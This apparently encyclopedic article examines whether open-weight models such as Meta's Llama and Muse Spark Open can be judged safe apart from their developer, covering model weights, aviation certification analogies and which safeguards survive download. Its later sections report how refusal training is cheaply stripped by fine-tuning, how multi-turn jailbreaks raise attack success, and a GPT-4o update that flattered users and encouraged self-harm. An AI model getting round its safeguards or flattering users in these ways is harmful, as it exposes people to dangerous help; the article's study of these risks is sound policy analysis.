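# Whether open-weight models such as Meta's Llama can be judged safe separately from their developer's conduct

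## Open-weight models and Meta's releases from Llama to Muse Spark Open

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its trained parameters, or weights, for anyone to download, run and modify. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has published such models since 2023, first as Llama and since August 2026 as Muse. The Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai also publish the weights of their main model series, and OpenAI released an open-weight model called gpt-oss in August 2025. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are closed, which means people can use them only through services running on computers that their developers control.

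### What the weights are and what a download allows

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To choose the next token, the computer turns the text so far into numbers and puts them through a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the fixed numbers in that calculation. They start out random. During training, the model predicts the next token of a passage, and the training program measures the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After an enormous number of these steps, the weights hold whatever the model has learned about grammar, chemistry or programming. An engineer cannot tell what the model will do by reading the weights, as one often can with ordinary program code.

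The weights are still just a file. *Muse Glimmer* (2026), by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, puts the size of that 30-billion-parameter Meta model at about 60 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, or about 18 gigabytes when compressed. The full version fits on a single data-centre chip and the compressed one on a high-end laptop. The software that runs the file is public too. *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), from Hugging Face, which runs a large model-sharing website, includes a script of a few dozen lines that downloads the weights and has the model write a joke.

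A closed model runs on the company's servers, and requests reach it through a website, an app, or an application programming interface (API) that other programs use. The company can therefore read a request, block it, close the account behind it, or withdraw the model. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, automatically screens requests for signs of hacking or biological weapons work, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. A downloaded model comes with no such screening, and the developer cannot take it back.

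However, many people who use open-weight models never download them. They use the API of a company that hosts the weights on its own servers, which is much like using a closed model except that the host, rather than the developer, controls how the model is served. Meta did not offer Muse Glimmer through its own API when the model came out, so third parties handled any filtering or logging for people who used it online.

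People who download a model can also change it, mostly by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data. Fine-tuning can give the model a skill, a style or a specialist field, and it costs far less than training from scratch. For Muse Glimmer, Hugging Face gives one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory as the practical minimum for LoRA, a light method that trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Adjusting all the weights takes eight such chips.

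Refusal training is fine-tuning that the developer does before release. After its first round of training, a model tends to continue any text it is given, harmful or not. The developer then trains it on examples of dangerous requests, favouring answers that decline them, until declining becomes the likely response. That tendency is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, and anyone able to fine-tune the model can train against it. *Media Monitor*, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that researchers have found this surprisingly easy.

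Open weights are not the same as open source, although companies and newspapers often call open-weight models "open source". In *Open Language Models* (2026), Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, reserves the term for releases that also include the training data and code, so that others can study or repeat the work. Few prominent models qualify. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the account of its training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. An outsider with the weights can thus run a model as often as they like and still not know what went into it. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* also notes that the data and the development history can stay opaque.

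### From developer to user

Several organisations usually stand between the training of an open-weight model and its effect on somebody's life. The fullest account of them is *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) by the non-profit coalition Partnership on AI, which later expanded it to cover open models in particular. One example in the guidance, a medical model called Meditron, shows the whole chain.

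Meta is the developer of Llama because it trained the model and published the weights. A research team, the modifier, then fine-tuned Llama for medicine to create Meditron. Hugging Face, the host, stores models of this kind and makes them available to others. Suppose a software firm builds Meditron into an app that answers patients' questions for a clinic, adding its own instructions to the model and filters on the answers. The firm is the application builder, and a patient who asks about a rash is the user. A downstream actor is anyone who modifies, hosts, builds on or uses the weights after release, which here includes everyone except Meta.

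Real cases are rarely so orderly. Meta is both developer and application builder when it runs a chatbot on its own models, and Hugging Face both stores models and rents out the machines to run them. A person who wants to misuse a model can skip most of the chain by downloading the weights, fine-tuning them at home and questioning the model directly, with no host watching the traffic and no application builder filtering it. Partnership on AI recommends that developers filter the training data, hosts moderate what they store, and modifiers and application builders add filters suited to their purpose. These measures are sensible for the clinic's app, but the last two do little to stop a person working alone.

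### Meta's releases, 2023 to 2026

Lambert's timeline of important open-weight models begins with Meta's LLaMA in February 2023. Meta followed it with Llama 2 in July 2023, Llama 3 in April 2024 and Llama 3.1 in July 2024, and the largest version grew from 65 billion parameters to 405 billion. These models started well behind closed ones. On the research firm SemiAnalysis's average of four tests, scaled so that the best result of the period counts as 100, the largest Llama 2 scored 39.9 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. By its account, open models closed that gap only with Llama 3.1, when OpenAI had already released GPT-4o.

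Llama 4 came out in April 2025. It was the last of the line, and Meta published no further weights for sixteen months.

In the meantime Meta rebuilt its AI work and, on 8 April 2026, launched Muse Spark as a closed model. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* called it the company's first AI model without open weights. People could use it on Meta's website and in its app, and Meta gave a few partners a preview of the API. Fortune (2026) judged this access more restrictive than access to rivals' paid models. Even then, Meta said it hoped to make later versions open.

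In its launch announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta credited the model's refusals on biological and chemical weapons to filtered training data, safety training and guardrails in the surrounding system. It found the model within safe margins "given its deployment context", which was a service running on Meta's own machines. That finding does not by itself apply to a model that other people download and run on their own computers.

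Meta returned to open weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, the 30-billion-parameter model mentioned above. It made Glimmer by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's output, and released it under Apache 2.0, a standard and very permissive software licence. Glimmer scored 35 on Artificial Analysis's general index of ability. Meta's previous open-weight release, a Llama 4 model, scored 14, and Muse Spark 1.2, which was still closed, scored 57. The same day, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a long essay in favour of distributing advanced AI widely and promised developers access to Muse Spark 1.2 as well, as ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) reported.

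The larger release came on 15 October 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token. It can run on two Apple desktop computers with a terabyte of memory between them, which are expensive for a household but which a company or a criminal group could easily afford. On the first day, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face all offered the weights for download, and Together AI, Fireworks AI, Groq and several other firms offered to run the model for customers. Meta invited developers to fine-tune the model and named the software to use. Because the weights were to be public, Meta also gave the model additional safety training, so the published model is not identical to the earlier closed one.

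Shortly before Muse Spark Open, Meta launched a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, which it keeps closed. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Alexandr Wang, speaking for the company, said Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. Meta therefore decides model by model whether to release the weights.

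### Where open-weight models stand now

The phrase "most capable US open-weight model" was carefully limited to the US, since the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, the Japanese edition of the firm's comparison of open-weight models, puts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Tencent's Hy4 at the top, followed by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which makes it much larger than any model Meta has published. Moonshot launched it on 23 October 2026 and posted the weights twelve days later, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

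All of these trail the best closed models, though estimates of the lag vary with the method. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, an American model, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, whose work on the subject is collected in *Open-weight models*, put the average lag at four months in May 2026. In October it found a longer lag of six to seven months for skill at cyberattack and defence. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. One likely reason for the difference is that public questions end up in training data and inflate the scores of models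 trained on them, in which case the secret tests measure the lag more accurately.

Rankings change too quickly to rely on heavily. Mozilla found open models in fifth to eighth place on Artificial Analysis's index on 1 September 2026, but six weeks later, by MIT Technology Review's count, closed models held all of the top eight places. The lag between closed and open models has been steadier and is more useful for judging safety. If it holds, an ability that first appears in a closed model, behind a company's filters and account checks, will be available within a year in a model that people can download and run without them. Somewhat later, it may run on consumer hardware. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

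People now disagree publicly about whether that is alarming or welcome. In late September 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that GLM-5.3 poses a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone can download and modify it, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours caution about such releases. Jensen Huang, who heads the chip maker Nvidia, wants the United States to build more open models. *Media Monitor* also cites Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, who thinks the clearest argument for openness is that it keeps power over the technology from concentrating in a few hands. Zuckerberg makes a similar argument in his essay. These positions concern whether companies should publish weights at all, not how to assess a particular model once its weights are public.

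People disagree about whether an open-weight model can be judged safe separately from the company that made it, and about who is responsible for the harm if somebody misuses it. The file behaves the same on a given computer regardless of who trained it, which suggests judging the file alone. But the developer chose the training data, ran the tests before release, and made the irreversible decision to publish it.

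## What is being judged when a model is called safe

Someone who calls Muse Spark Open safe might mean the weights alone, the weights together with the documents and filters Meta published with them, a particular chatbot that runs on them, or Meta itself. It is easy to switch between these judgements without noticing.

### Four things that can be called safe

Model weights harm nobody until someone runs them, so calling them safe is a claim about what people could do with them, using whatever instructions, tools and further training they choose to add.

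The released package includes the weights, the licence, the model card (the developer's description of the model and its test results) and sometimes companion filters. With Llama 3, Meta also released Llama Guard 2, a separate model trained to detect objectionable content, and Llama Code Shield, which filters insecure code out of the main model's output. The AI Alliance's *Trust and Safety at Meta* notes that Meta presented Llama Guard 2 as a starting point, not a universal solution. Nobody has to install the filters, so the weights can be dangerous even if the package as a whole is good.

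A deployed system is a model together with the filters, monitoring, tools and accounts through which people use it. The same model file can run in thousands of such systems, which may behave very differently. EHO Musings' blog post *Open vs. Closed Weights* (2026) cites OpenAI as saying that a model's propensity to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with ChatGPT's production software and standing instructions, compared with the barer set-up of a cybersecurity experiment.

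Calling the developer safe means judging whether its people habitually test thoroughly, publish bad results along with good ones, and fix faults. That judgement bears on their future models as well as the one in question.

Meta's own ratings show how much the verdicts can differ for a single model. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta typically begins by testing a version without safety measures. A rating of "high" means that deploying the model could contribute substantially to one of the catastrophes the framework lists, such as the spread of known biological weapons to people with little skill. Meta may then deploy the model only if safeguards bring the risk down to "moderate or lower". According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026), Muse Spark 1.1 reached the high threshold before safeguards, although not for loss of human control. Meta judged that several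 layers of safeguards brought the remaining risk down to moderate or lower, and it released the model as a closed service. Both ratings can be correct, because the first applies to the model without safeguards and the second to a service that Meta runs and monitors.

Meta had already acted on this difference in April, with the first Muse Spark. Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer, told Bloomberg that the model had triggered some high-risk areas in early training, particularly in biology. Telecomlive's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy* gives such risks as the reason Meta did not publish the weights. Meta thus consistently held that the model was fit to serve to the public but that its weights were not fit to release.

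Muse Spark Open is a retrained form of a later version, as the title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) indicates, so none of these ratings carries over to it automatically. Meta announced in October that the model had met the thresholds for release under a newer framework. Meta had published a model card by then, but the full evaluation report was still to come. A reader could, without contradiction, have accepted Meta's verdict on the file, found the package incomplete, trusted a reputable host's version more than a stranger's copy, and thought poorly of Meta because of Facebook.

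### The argument for judging the model apart from its maker

The case for leaving the developer out of it can be set out in four lines:

1. The weights fix what the model can do.
2. How much harm results depends on what the model can do and on how people use it.
3. The developer's other behaviour changes neither the weights nor the use.
4. So the developer's other behaviour is irrelevant to whether the model is safe.

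The argument is appealing because people's feelings about a developer are not evidence about its model. Someone can't infer what chemistry knowledge Muse Spark Open contains from their resentment of how Meta has treated Facebook's users, or conclude that gpt-oss is harmless because they admire OpenAI.

A model's weights determine what people can obtain from it with a given amount of skill, money and equipment, whoever trained it. A model that fails to break into a network at the first attempt may succeed with ten attempts, a set of hacking tools and a program that feeds each result back to it. Further training can also add abilities. Meta's framework therefore commits the company, when it is considering publishing a model's weights, to training the model on the dangerous subject before testing it, to estimate the most that anyone could get out of it. Judging a model's abilities thus requires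 information about the resources available to users but not about the developer's conduct, so the two can still be judged separately.

One might object that the developer's conduct obviously matters, because the developer chose the training data and did the safety training. It does matter, but it acts through the file. If a developer removed weapons research from the training data, the benefit lies in what the weights now lack, and an identical file produced by accident would have the same benefit. In the notation of probability:

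P(harm | weights, use, developer's history) = P(harm | weights, use)

The left side is the probability of harm for someone who knows the weights, the use and everything the developer did before release. The right side leaves out what the developer did. The two are equal because the developer's past actions can affect the outcome only through the weights and the use. Statisticians say that the weights and the use "screen off" that history.

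The premise about the developer's other behaviour is weaker, because a developer can still influence how a model is used after release. It can warn of a flaw, publish a corrected version, explain which tasks the model does badly, or advertise it for those tasks. But Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that the host of a closed model can install a fix for everyone, while a fix to an open-weight model helps only where downstream developers adopt it. A firm that sells software to hospitals has good reason to do so, whereas someone using the model to write ransomware will keep the old version if it is more useful. Maintenance after release therefore does much more to prevent accidents than to prevent deliberate misuse.

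The narrower premise that remains is that a developer's conduct makes no difference to the harm a model does if it affects neither the model file nor the people who use it. Facebook's advertising practices probably affect neither, but the quality of Meta's documentation affects the people who use the model.

### Whether safety belongs to a model at all

The remaining premise is that harm depends on how a model is used as well as what it can do. Some writers think this means it makes no sense to call a model itself safe, or to judge its safety separately from its developer's conduct.

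In *AI safety is not a model property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that, with a few exceptions, asking whether an AI is safe makes sense only in a specified context. Their clearest example is phishing, where the email itself is an ordinary request to open a link before some deadline. The malicious part is the linked page, which is not shown to the model, so a model could refuse all such requests only by refusing to write emails. They find the same problem in biology, where most questions a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask are also asked by honest students of synthetic biology. In disinformation, a propagandist can have the model summarise true news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. They conclude that defences belong mainly outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. For example, email scanners and lists of malicious links work equally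 well whether a person or a machine wrote the message.

Engineers reached a similar view long before chatbots. Nancy Leveson of MIT, who studies accidents in software-controlled systems, wrote that "safety is a system property, not a component property," in a passage quoted in *System safety engineering* (2014). On this account, accidents often come from interactions between parts rather than from one part breaking. A handbook chapter, *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), applies the idea to AI and counts the people and institutions around the software as parts of the system.

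The standard illustration is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to at least six patients between 1985 and 1987. Its makers had reused software from an earlier machine, the Therac-20, which had mechanical and electrical interlocks that stopped the beam when the software went wrong. Because of those interlocks, the software's faults had gone almost unnoticed. The Therac-25 relied on the software alone, and the same faults led to patients' deaths. An inspector could not have judged whether the code was safe without knowing which machine it would run on.

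The essay *AI Safety Is a Category Error* takes this point to its extreme. Its example is an app that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog", however clever the model inside is and whatever it may be planning. The argument is correct about the app, but it gives little reassurance about published weights, because whoever downloads them decides what the outputs are.

All this shows that nobody can certify a model as harmless in every use, but some models can still be more dangerous than others. The phishing example works because writing a plausible email takes no unusual ability. Finding an unknown flaw in a widely used program and turning it into a working attack does take unusual ability, and a model that lacks it is useless for that purpose in any context. Narayanan and Kapoor in effect accept that models differ in this way, since they want testers to give early warning when models become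 able to automate a whole cyberattack. They also exempt from their argument some content, such as sexual images of children, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it. In reply to them, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) argues that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that a blanket rule against either is unhelpful. The Therac-25 also supports this reply. The system turned the fault into overdoses, but the fault was in the software, and software without it would have been better in both machines.

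In chemical safety, the hazard of a substance is its capacity to cause harm, and the risk is the chance of harm given how people handle it. Concentrated sulphuric acid is more hazardous than vinegar even when both are locked in a cupboard. (Leveson uses "hazard" differently, for a dangerous state of the whole system.) Applying the chemists' distinction to AI, one can say that safety depends on the system and that some models are still more hazardous than others.

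EHO Musings offers a rough formula along these lines:

Operational risk ∝ (reasoning × tools × authority × connectivity × persistence × scale) / (containment × monitoring × policy enforcement)

The weights supply the reasoning, and the system supplies nearly everything else. The formula came from the blogger's chat with an AI model, and nobody has measured its terms, so it is only an illustration. Because the terms multiply, the risks of two models placed in the same system differ only by the ratio of their reasoning. Good containment reduces both risks but does not make them equal. They become equal only if a term in the formula's numerator is zero, and the hot-dog app comes close to that by giving its model no tools and no authority.

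Tse and colleagues similarly divide the matter into the deployment environment, the source of the threat, the model's enabling capability and the resilience of society. They accept that a change of environment can greatly alter a model's risk while its capabilities stay the same. They conclude that developers should still judge the model, but should set the level of capability that triggers concern lower for open weights, because publishing them means giving up control of the environment. Z.ai, which co-wrote the framework, publishes its own models' weights, so it has no obvious motive to exaggerate this point.

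Because safety depends on context, it is harder to judge for an open-weight model, but the judgement is still meaningful. The developer of a closed model can assess the specific system it has in mind, but a developer that publishes weights has to consider the full range of systems that people could realistically build, including those with no filters and a hostile operator. A finding about the model alone can still be useful if it holds across that range. A comment below the essay *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* gives an example from a closed model. According to the commenter, tests of GPT-4 by the evaluation group ARC showed that it was unlikely to fail in certain dangerous ways inside any system that was not already dangerous without it.

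### Two publishers, one file

Suppose two companies publish byte-for-byte identical copies of a model. Anyone can confirm the match by comparing the files' checksums, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. One company has spent three months testing the model, publishes every result, and employs people to handle fault reports. The other uploads the file with a chart of benchmark scores and does no further work on it.

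If a careful company and a careless one release identical model files, the files are equally hazardous on the day of release. A criminal gains as much from either, and a clinic gets the same mistakes whichever it runs. Calling the careful company's file safe and the careless company's file dangerous would be a judgment about the companies.

*Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* compares models with metal rods, which engineers test for particular loads and temperatures and then pass or fail for a particular job. It argues that a model is unsafe if its developer releases it without stating what it can safely do or checking it against a standard. One commenter disagrees with this use of "unsafe", arguing that a car built with the same rod is equally safe whether the rod meets a safety standard or no standard exists, though using the rod without a standard would be foolish. I think the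 commenter is right as far as hazard is concerned, because testing a rod gives the buyer more reason to trust it but does not make it stronger.

The evidence differs in a way that is easy to misdescribe. Once somebody notices that the checksums match, the careful company's results apply to both files, and the careless company gets the benefit of tests it never ran. The gap opens when the careful company drops out of the story. The remaining file has not changed, but an assessor now has a chart of scores and whatever tests they can run themselves. In the earlier notation, an assessor never knows everything that follows from the weights. They know some test results, and

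P(harm | test results, use, developer's history) need not equal P(harm | test results, use)

because the history includes who ran the tests, how hard they looked and whether they left out the bad news. The weights screen off the developer's past, but a handful of results does not.

In 2025, OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for extra testing, which included deliberately training it for malicious tasks, and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks and presented no comparable evaluations. Those models may have been just as safe as gpt-oss, but outsiders had less evidence to judge them by. Even OpenAI had tested its model against its own framework, with no external oversight.

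The two companies also differ in how they maintain the model after release. Suppose that six months later a researcher finds that it gives wrong drug doses when asked in Portuguese. The careful company publishes a warning and a corrected file, and many of its users switch. The careless company's users keep running the original. The systems in use now differ, even though the two companies originally released identical files.

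The companies also differ in blame, though not always in the careful company's favour. The careless company is at fault for exposing other people to a danger it had not investigated, even if nothing goes wrong. But if the careful company's tests revealed substantial help with a weapon and it published anyway, it did knowingly what the careless company did in ignorance. Narayanan and Kapoor see an incentive problem here, because a developer that discovers its model is good for hacking, and cannot prevent such use, must either hold the model back or admit to releasing it knowingly. It is therefore better off not finding out. If blame depended only on knowledge, it would be prudent to release a model without testing it.

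The argument for separate judgement contains three claims that need separate defences. The first, the hazard claim, is that a model's danger depends on its weights and the world, not on who made it. The example of the identical files strongly supports this claim, as long as "the world" includes whatever the developer does after release.

The evidence claim is that an assessor can establish a model's safety without relying on knowledge of its developer. This does not follow from the hazard claim, because people cannot determine a model's behaviour from its weights alone. Whether the evidence claim is true therefore depends on how much assessors can learn from independent testing, which may vary from one danger to another.

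The responsibility claim is that once weights are public, the people who misuse them are responsible for the misuse and the developer is not. Facts about how hazardous a model is cannot settle this. Narayanan and Kapoor think most defences belong outside the model, but they also think developers morally ought to bear some of the costs of harmful use because they profit from beneficial use. A person can consistently accept the hazard claim and reject the other two.

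### How aviation judges the aircraft and its maker

Aviation regulators assess aircraft designs and the companies behind them separately. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate for an aircraft design once the manufacturer has shown that the design meets published standards. A separate production certificate covers the manufacturer's ability to build aircraft that match the design. In the European Union, a company seeking a type certificate for an airliner must also get approval as a design organisation by showing that it has the staff, procedures and internal checks for the work.

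A type certificate can pass from one company to another and remain valid, because the sale does not make the design more dangerous. But European rules allow the transfer only to an organisation that can take over the holder's duties, such as investigating faults in service and designing repairs. Much as with the identical files, the hazard depends on the design, while whoever holds the certificate is responsible for upkeep.

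Regulators also need to trust the manufacturer because they cannot check every calculation behind an airliner. The FAA authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to do part of the checking on the agency's behalf. This arrangement failed with the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in March 2017.

The aircraft had new software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and a false reading could set it off repeatedly. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds and had judged the outcome catastrophic. A 2020 investigation by the US House transportation committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this result. Boeing also persuaded the FAA to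 leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 killed 346 people.

The danger of the Boeing 737 MAX lay in its design and would have been the same if an honest company had designed it, so the crashes don't weaken the hazard claim. The evidence of safety failed because the FAA's verdict, though formally about the aircraft, relied on Boeing's tests and assumptions, and therefore on Boeing's candour. Regulators addressed both the design and the evidence. They grounded the aircraft and had Boeing redesign MCAS to compare two sensors, and the FAA flew its own tests before clearing the new version in November 2020. The FAA also took away Boeing's authority to sign off each new MAX as airworthy.

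The comparison between aircraft and AI models is imperfect. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers at the factory had not refitted four bolts. One reason to certify a manufacturer is to prevent such production defects, but this reason doesn't apply to published weights, because a checksum proves that a copy matches the original. Other differences make the publisher's decision weightier. Regulators can ground every aircraft of a type and they license the airlines and pilots who fly it, but nobody can withdraw a model from everyone who has downloaded it, and running one requires no licence. Aircraft certification also deals mainly with accidents, whereas much of the worry about open weights concerns people who mean harm.

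Boeing had to convince a regulator that could refuse to approve the 737. Meta wrote the framework used to evaluate Muse Spark Open, ran the evaluation itself, and announced that the model had passed before the full report was available. However, outsiders can download the model and test it themselves.

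## Which safeguards remain after the weights are downloaded

Anyone who downloads a model to test or misuse it receives it without some of its developer's safeguards. A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent harmful use, whether it is part of the weights, software that runs around them, or a clause in a contract. When Meta released Muse Spark Open, it reported "strong safeguards across risk categories measured". How reassuring that is depends on which safeguards still work on someone else's computer and how much effort it takes to undo them.

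| Safeguard | After download | Whom it still restrains |
|---|---|---|
| Account checks, monitoring and bans | Gone, unless a host adds its own | Customers of a careful host |
| Input and output filters | Optional | Users of an application whose builder installs them |
| Refusal training | In the weights, but cheap to remove | People who use the file as it came |
| Tamper-resistant training | In the weights, and somewhat dearer to remove | People with little time or skill |
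| Filtering of the training data | The knowledge stays missing until someone teaches or supplies it | Everyone at first, then fewer people as some retrain the model or give it search tools |
| Licence and acceptable-use policy | Binding in law, with nothing in the file to enforce it | People and firms the developer could find and sue |

### Monitoring, bans and recalls

Safeguards that run on the developer's own computers disappear completely once the weights are downloaded. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered people excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast this with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million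 times a month. If that model had had the same fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected file, but it could not have deleted the copies people had already downloaded.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that taking down the download page still slows the spread of a harmful model, and that a developer can make the model obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement.

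The developer also stops seeing what people do with the model, so it learns less about misuse and has a harder time making its next release decision.

A developer can keep these powers for a while by offering the model as a service before publishing the weights. Moonshot served Kimi K3 from 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July, according to *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article on a benchmark by the counter-terrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism. Casper and colleagues recommend staged releases because these let a developer spot unexpected uses and change its plans. But eleven days leaves little time for that, and someone who intends serious misuse has a strong reason to wait for the download.

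Hosts can watch and ban their own customers. A banned customer can go to another host or fetch the file.

### Filters

*Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (Meta, 2024) describes two filters that Meta published with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Llama Guard 3 recognises prohibited content in eight languages. An application can run it on each user's message before the main model sees the message, and on each answer before the user sees it, and block whatever Llama Guard flags. Prompt Guard classifies incoming text as harmless, a jailbreak or a prompt injection. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get round a model's safety training, and a prompt injection is an instruction hidden in outside material, such as a web page that the model is reading for the user.

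These filters can be very useful to the person who installs them. If a clinic runs a chatbot on Llama, a patient cannot switch off the clinic's filter, and neither can someone who hides instructions in a web page. But the filter does not protect anyone against whoever runs the model. The UK AI Security Institute says that users can easily disable such tools, but still considers them useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse.

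Transformer's *Meta's AI 'safeguards' are an elaborate fiction* objects to how Meta presented this arrangement. Meta's researchers had found that Llama 3 complied with clearly malicious prompts up to 26 percent of the time, and wrote that they expected deployers to add guardrails as good practice. That is a fair expectation of a bank or a clinic, but Transformer is right that it is wishful thinking to expect it of people who want the malicious answers.

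*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons. Where those safeguards are filters and account checks, they don't support publishing the weights.

### Refusals

The effects of refusal training remain in the downloaded weights, but a little further training can undo them. This is because refusal training mostly changes whether the model answers and leaves its knowledge intact. Making a model willing to discuss chemistry it already knows takes far less training than teaching it the chemistry.

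In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, an open model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed one, on small sets of harmful examples. According to Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, as few as ten examples were enough to compromise the safety training, at a cost of less than $0.20 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Both models are long out of date, but *Guardrails Under Test* reports that compromising the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter open model cost under $200 and left a refusal rate of roughly one percent.

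In May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety group, tried removing the refusals from newer models, and the Irish Times carried the report as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The Financial Times journalists removed them from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, using a free program and no specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions that the original had declined, including one about the lethal dose of a poison. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about releasing a toxic gas in a crowded room, wrote code for stealing credit card details and produced stories describing child sexual abuse.

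The program's author told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which others had downloaded 13 million times. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. These are his own counts, and many of the people involved must have had harmless reasons for wanting a model that never refuses. Still, the counts show that someone who wants to misuse a model no longer has to remove the safeguards themselves, since somebody else has usually done it and posted the result.

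This was a newspaper's demonstration, with a handful of published examples and no measure of how accurate or useful the answers were. The lethal dose of a well-known poison is already in reference books. The test is good evidence that the refusals can be removed, but weak evidence of how much harm the model can then help with.

For a more systematic benchmark, Tech Against Terrorism's staff graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, to requests for help with terrorism. Each request was a single message with no follow-up. The models refused outright 57 percent of the time, and in another 15 percent of cases they warned that the request was dangerous but answered it. Two of the 27 were versions with their safety training deliberately removed, and they complied with 89 and 100 percent of the requests.

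Removing the safeguards can make a model worse at other tasks. Removal is also harder on the largest models, although *Guardrails Under Test* reports that people have managed it on Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. It is not publicly known whether the newest and largest releases resist removal better. None of the results above is for Muse Spark Open, and Meta's additional safety training may have made removal harder or more damaging to performance in that model.

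Users can often get past a model's safeguards without altering the file. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), a study by Cisco's security researchers, compares eight open-weight models. The researchers used one AI model to write attacks and another to judge whether they had worked. Single messages succeeded against Llama 3.3 70B 16.7 percent of the time. The rate rose to 87.0 percent when the attacker could keep talking, starting with innocent questions or splitting a request into harmless-looking parts. For Google's Gemma 3 1B, the rates were 15.3 and 25.9 percent, and for the smaller gpt-oss model, 6.4 and 39.7 percent.

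Chang and colleagues attribute such gaps to the companies' priorities. In their view, Google stressed safety, while Meta put ability first and left developers "in the driver seat" on safety. Those priorities may be part of the explanation, but the comparison cannot establish this, because the Llama model has 70 billion parameters and the Gemma model has one billion. A model that small may fail to follow a long manipulative conversation, or may produce an answer too poor to count as harmful. Cisco also sells products that protect AI systems, and Chang and colleagues recommend buying such products. It is safer to conclude that a low failure rate on single questions does not reliably predict how a model behaves in a long conversation. A better score in conversation does not reliably predict how a model holds up to tampering either, since Gemma 3 was also one of the models whose altered versions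 did so badly in the Financial Times' test.

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. Casper and colleagues list ordinary, well-meant fine-tuning among the changes that have brought out harmful behaviour in models that had been fairly safe. Researchers who turn Llama into a medical model may thus weaken its refusals, and will find out only if they test for it.

### Making the safeguards harder to remove

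Researchers have tried to build safety training that resists removal. In one common approach, the developer imitates an attacker during training. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful material, measures how far the copy moves towards harmful answers, and adjusts the original so that the same attack achieves less. A related method, unlearning, is meant to erase particular knowledge from a finished model, whereas refusal training only discourages the model from using it.

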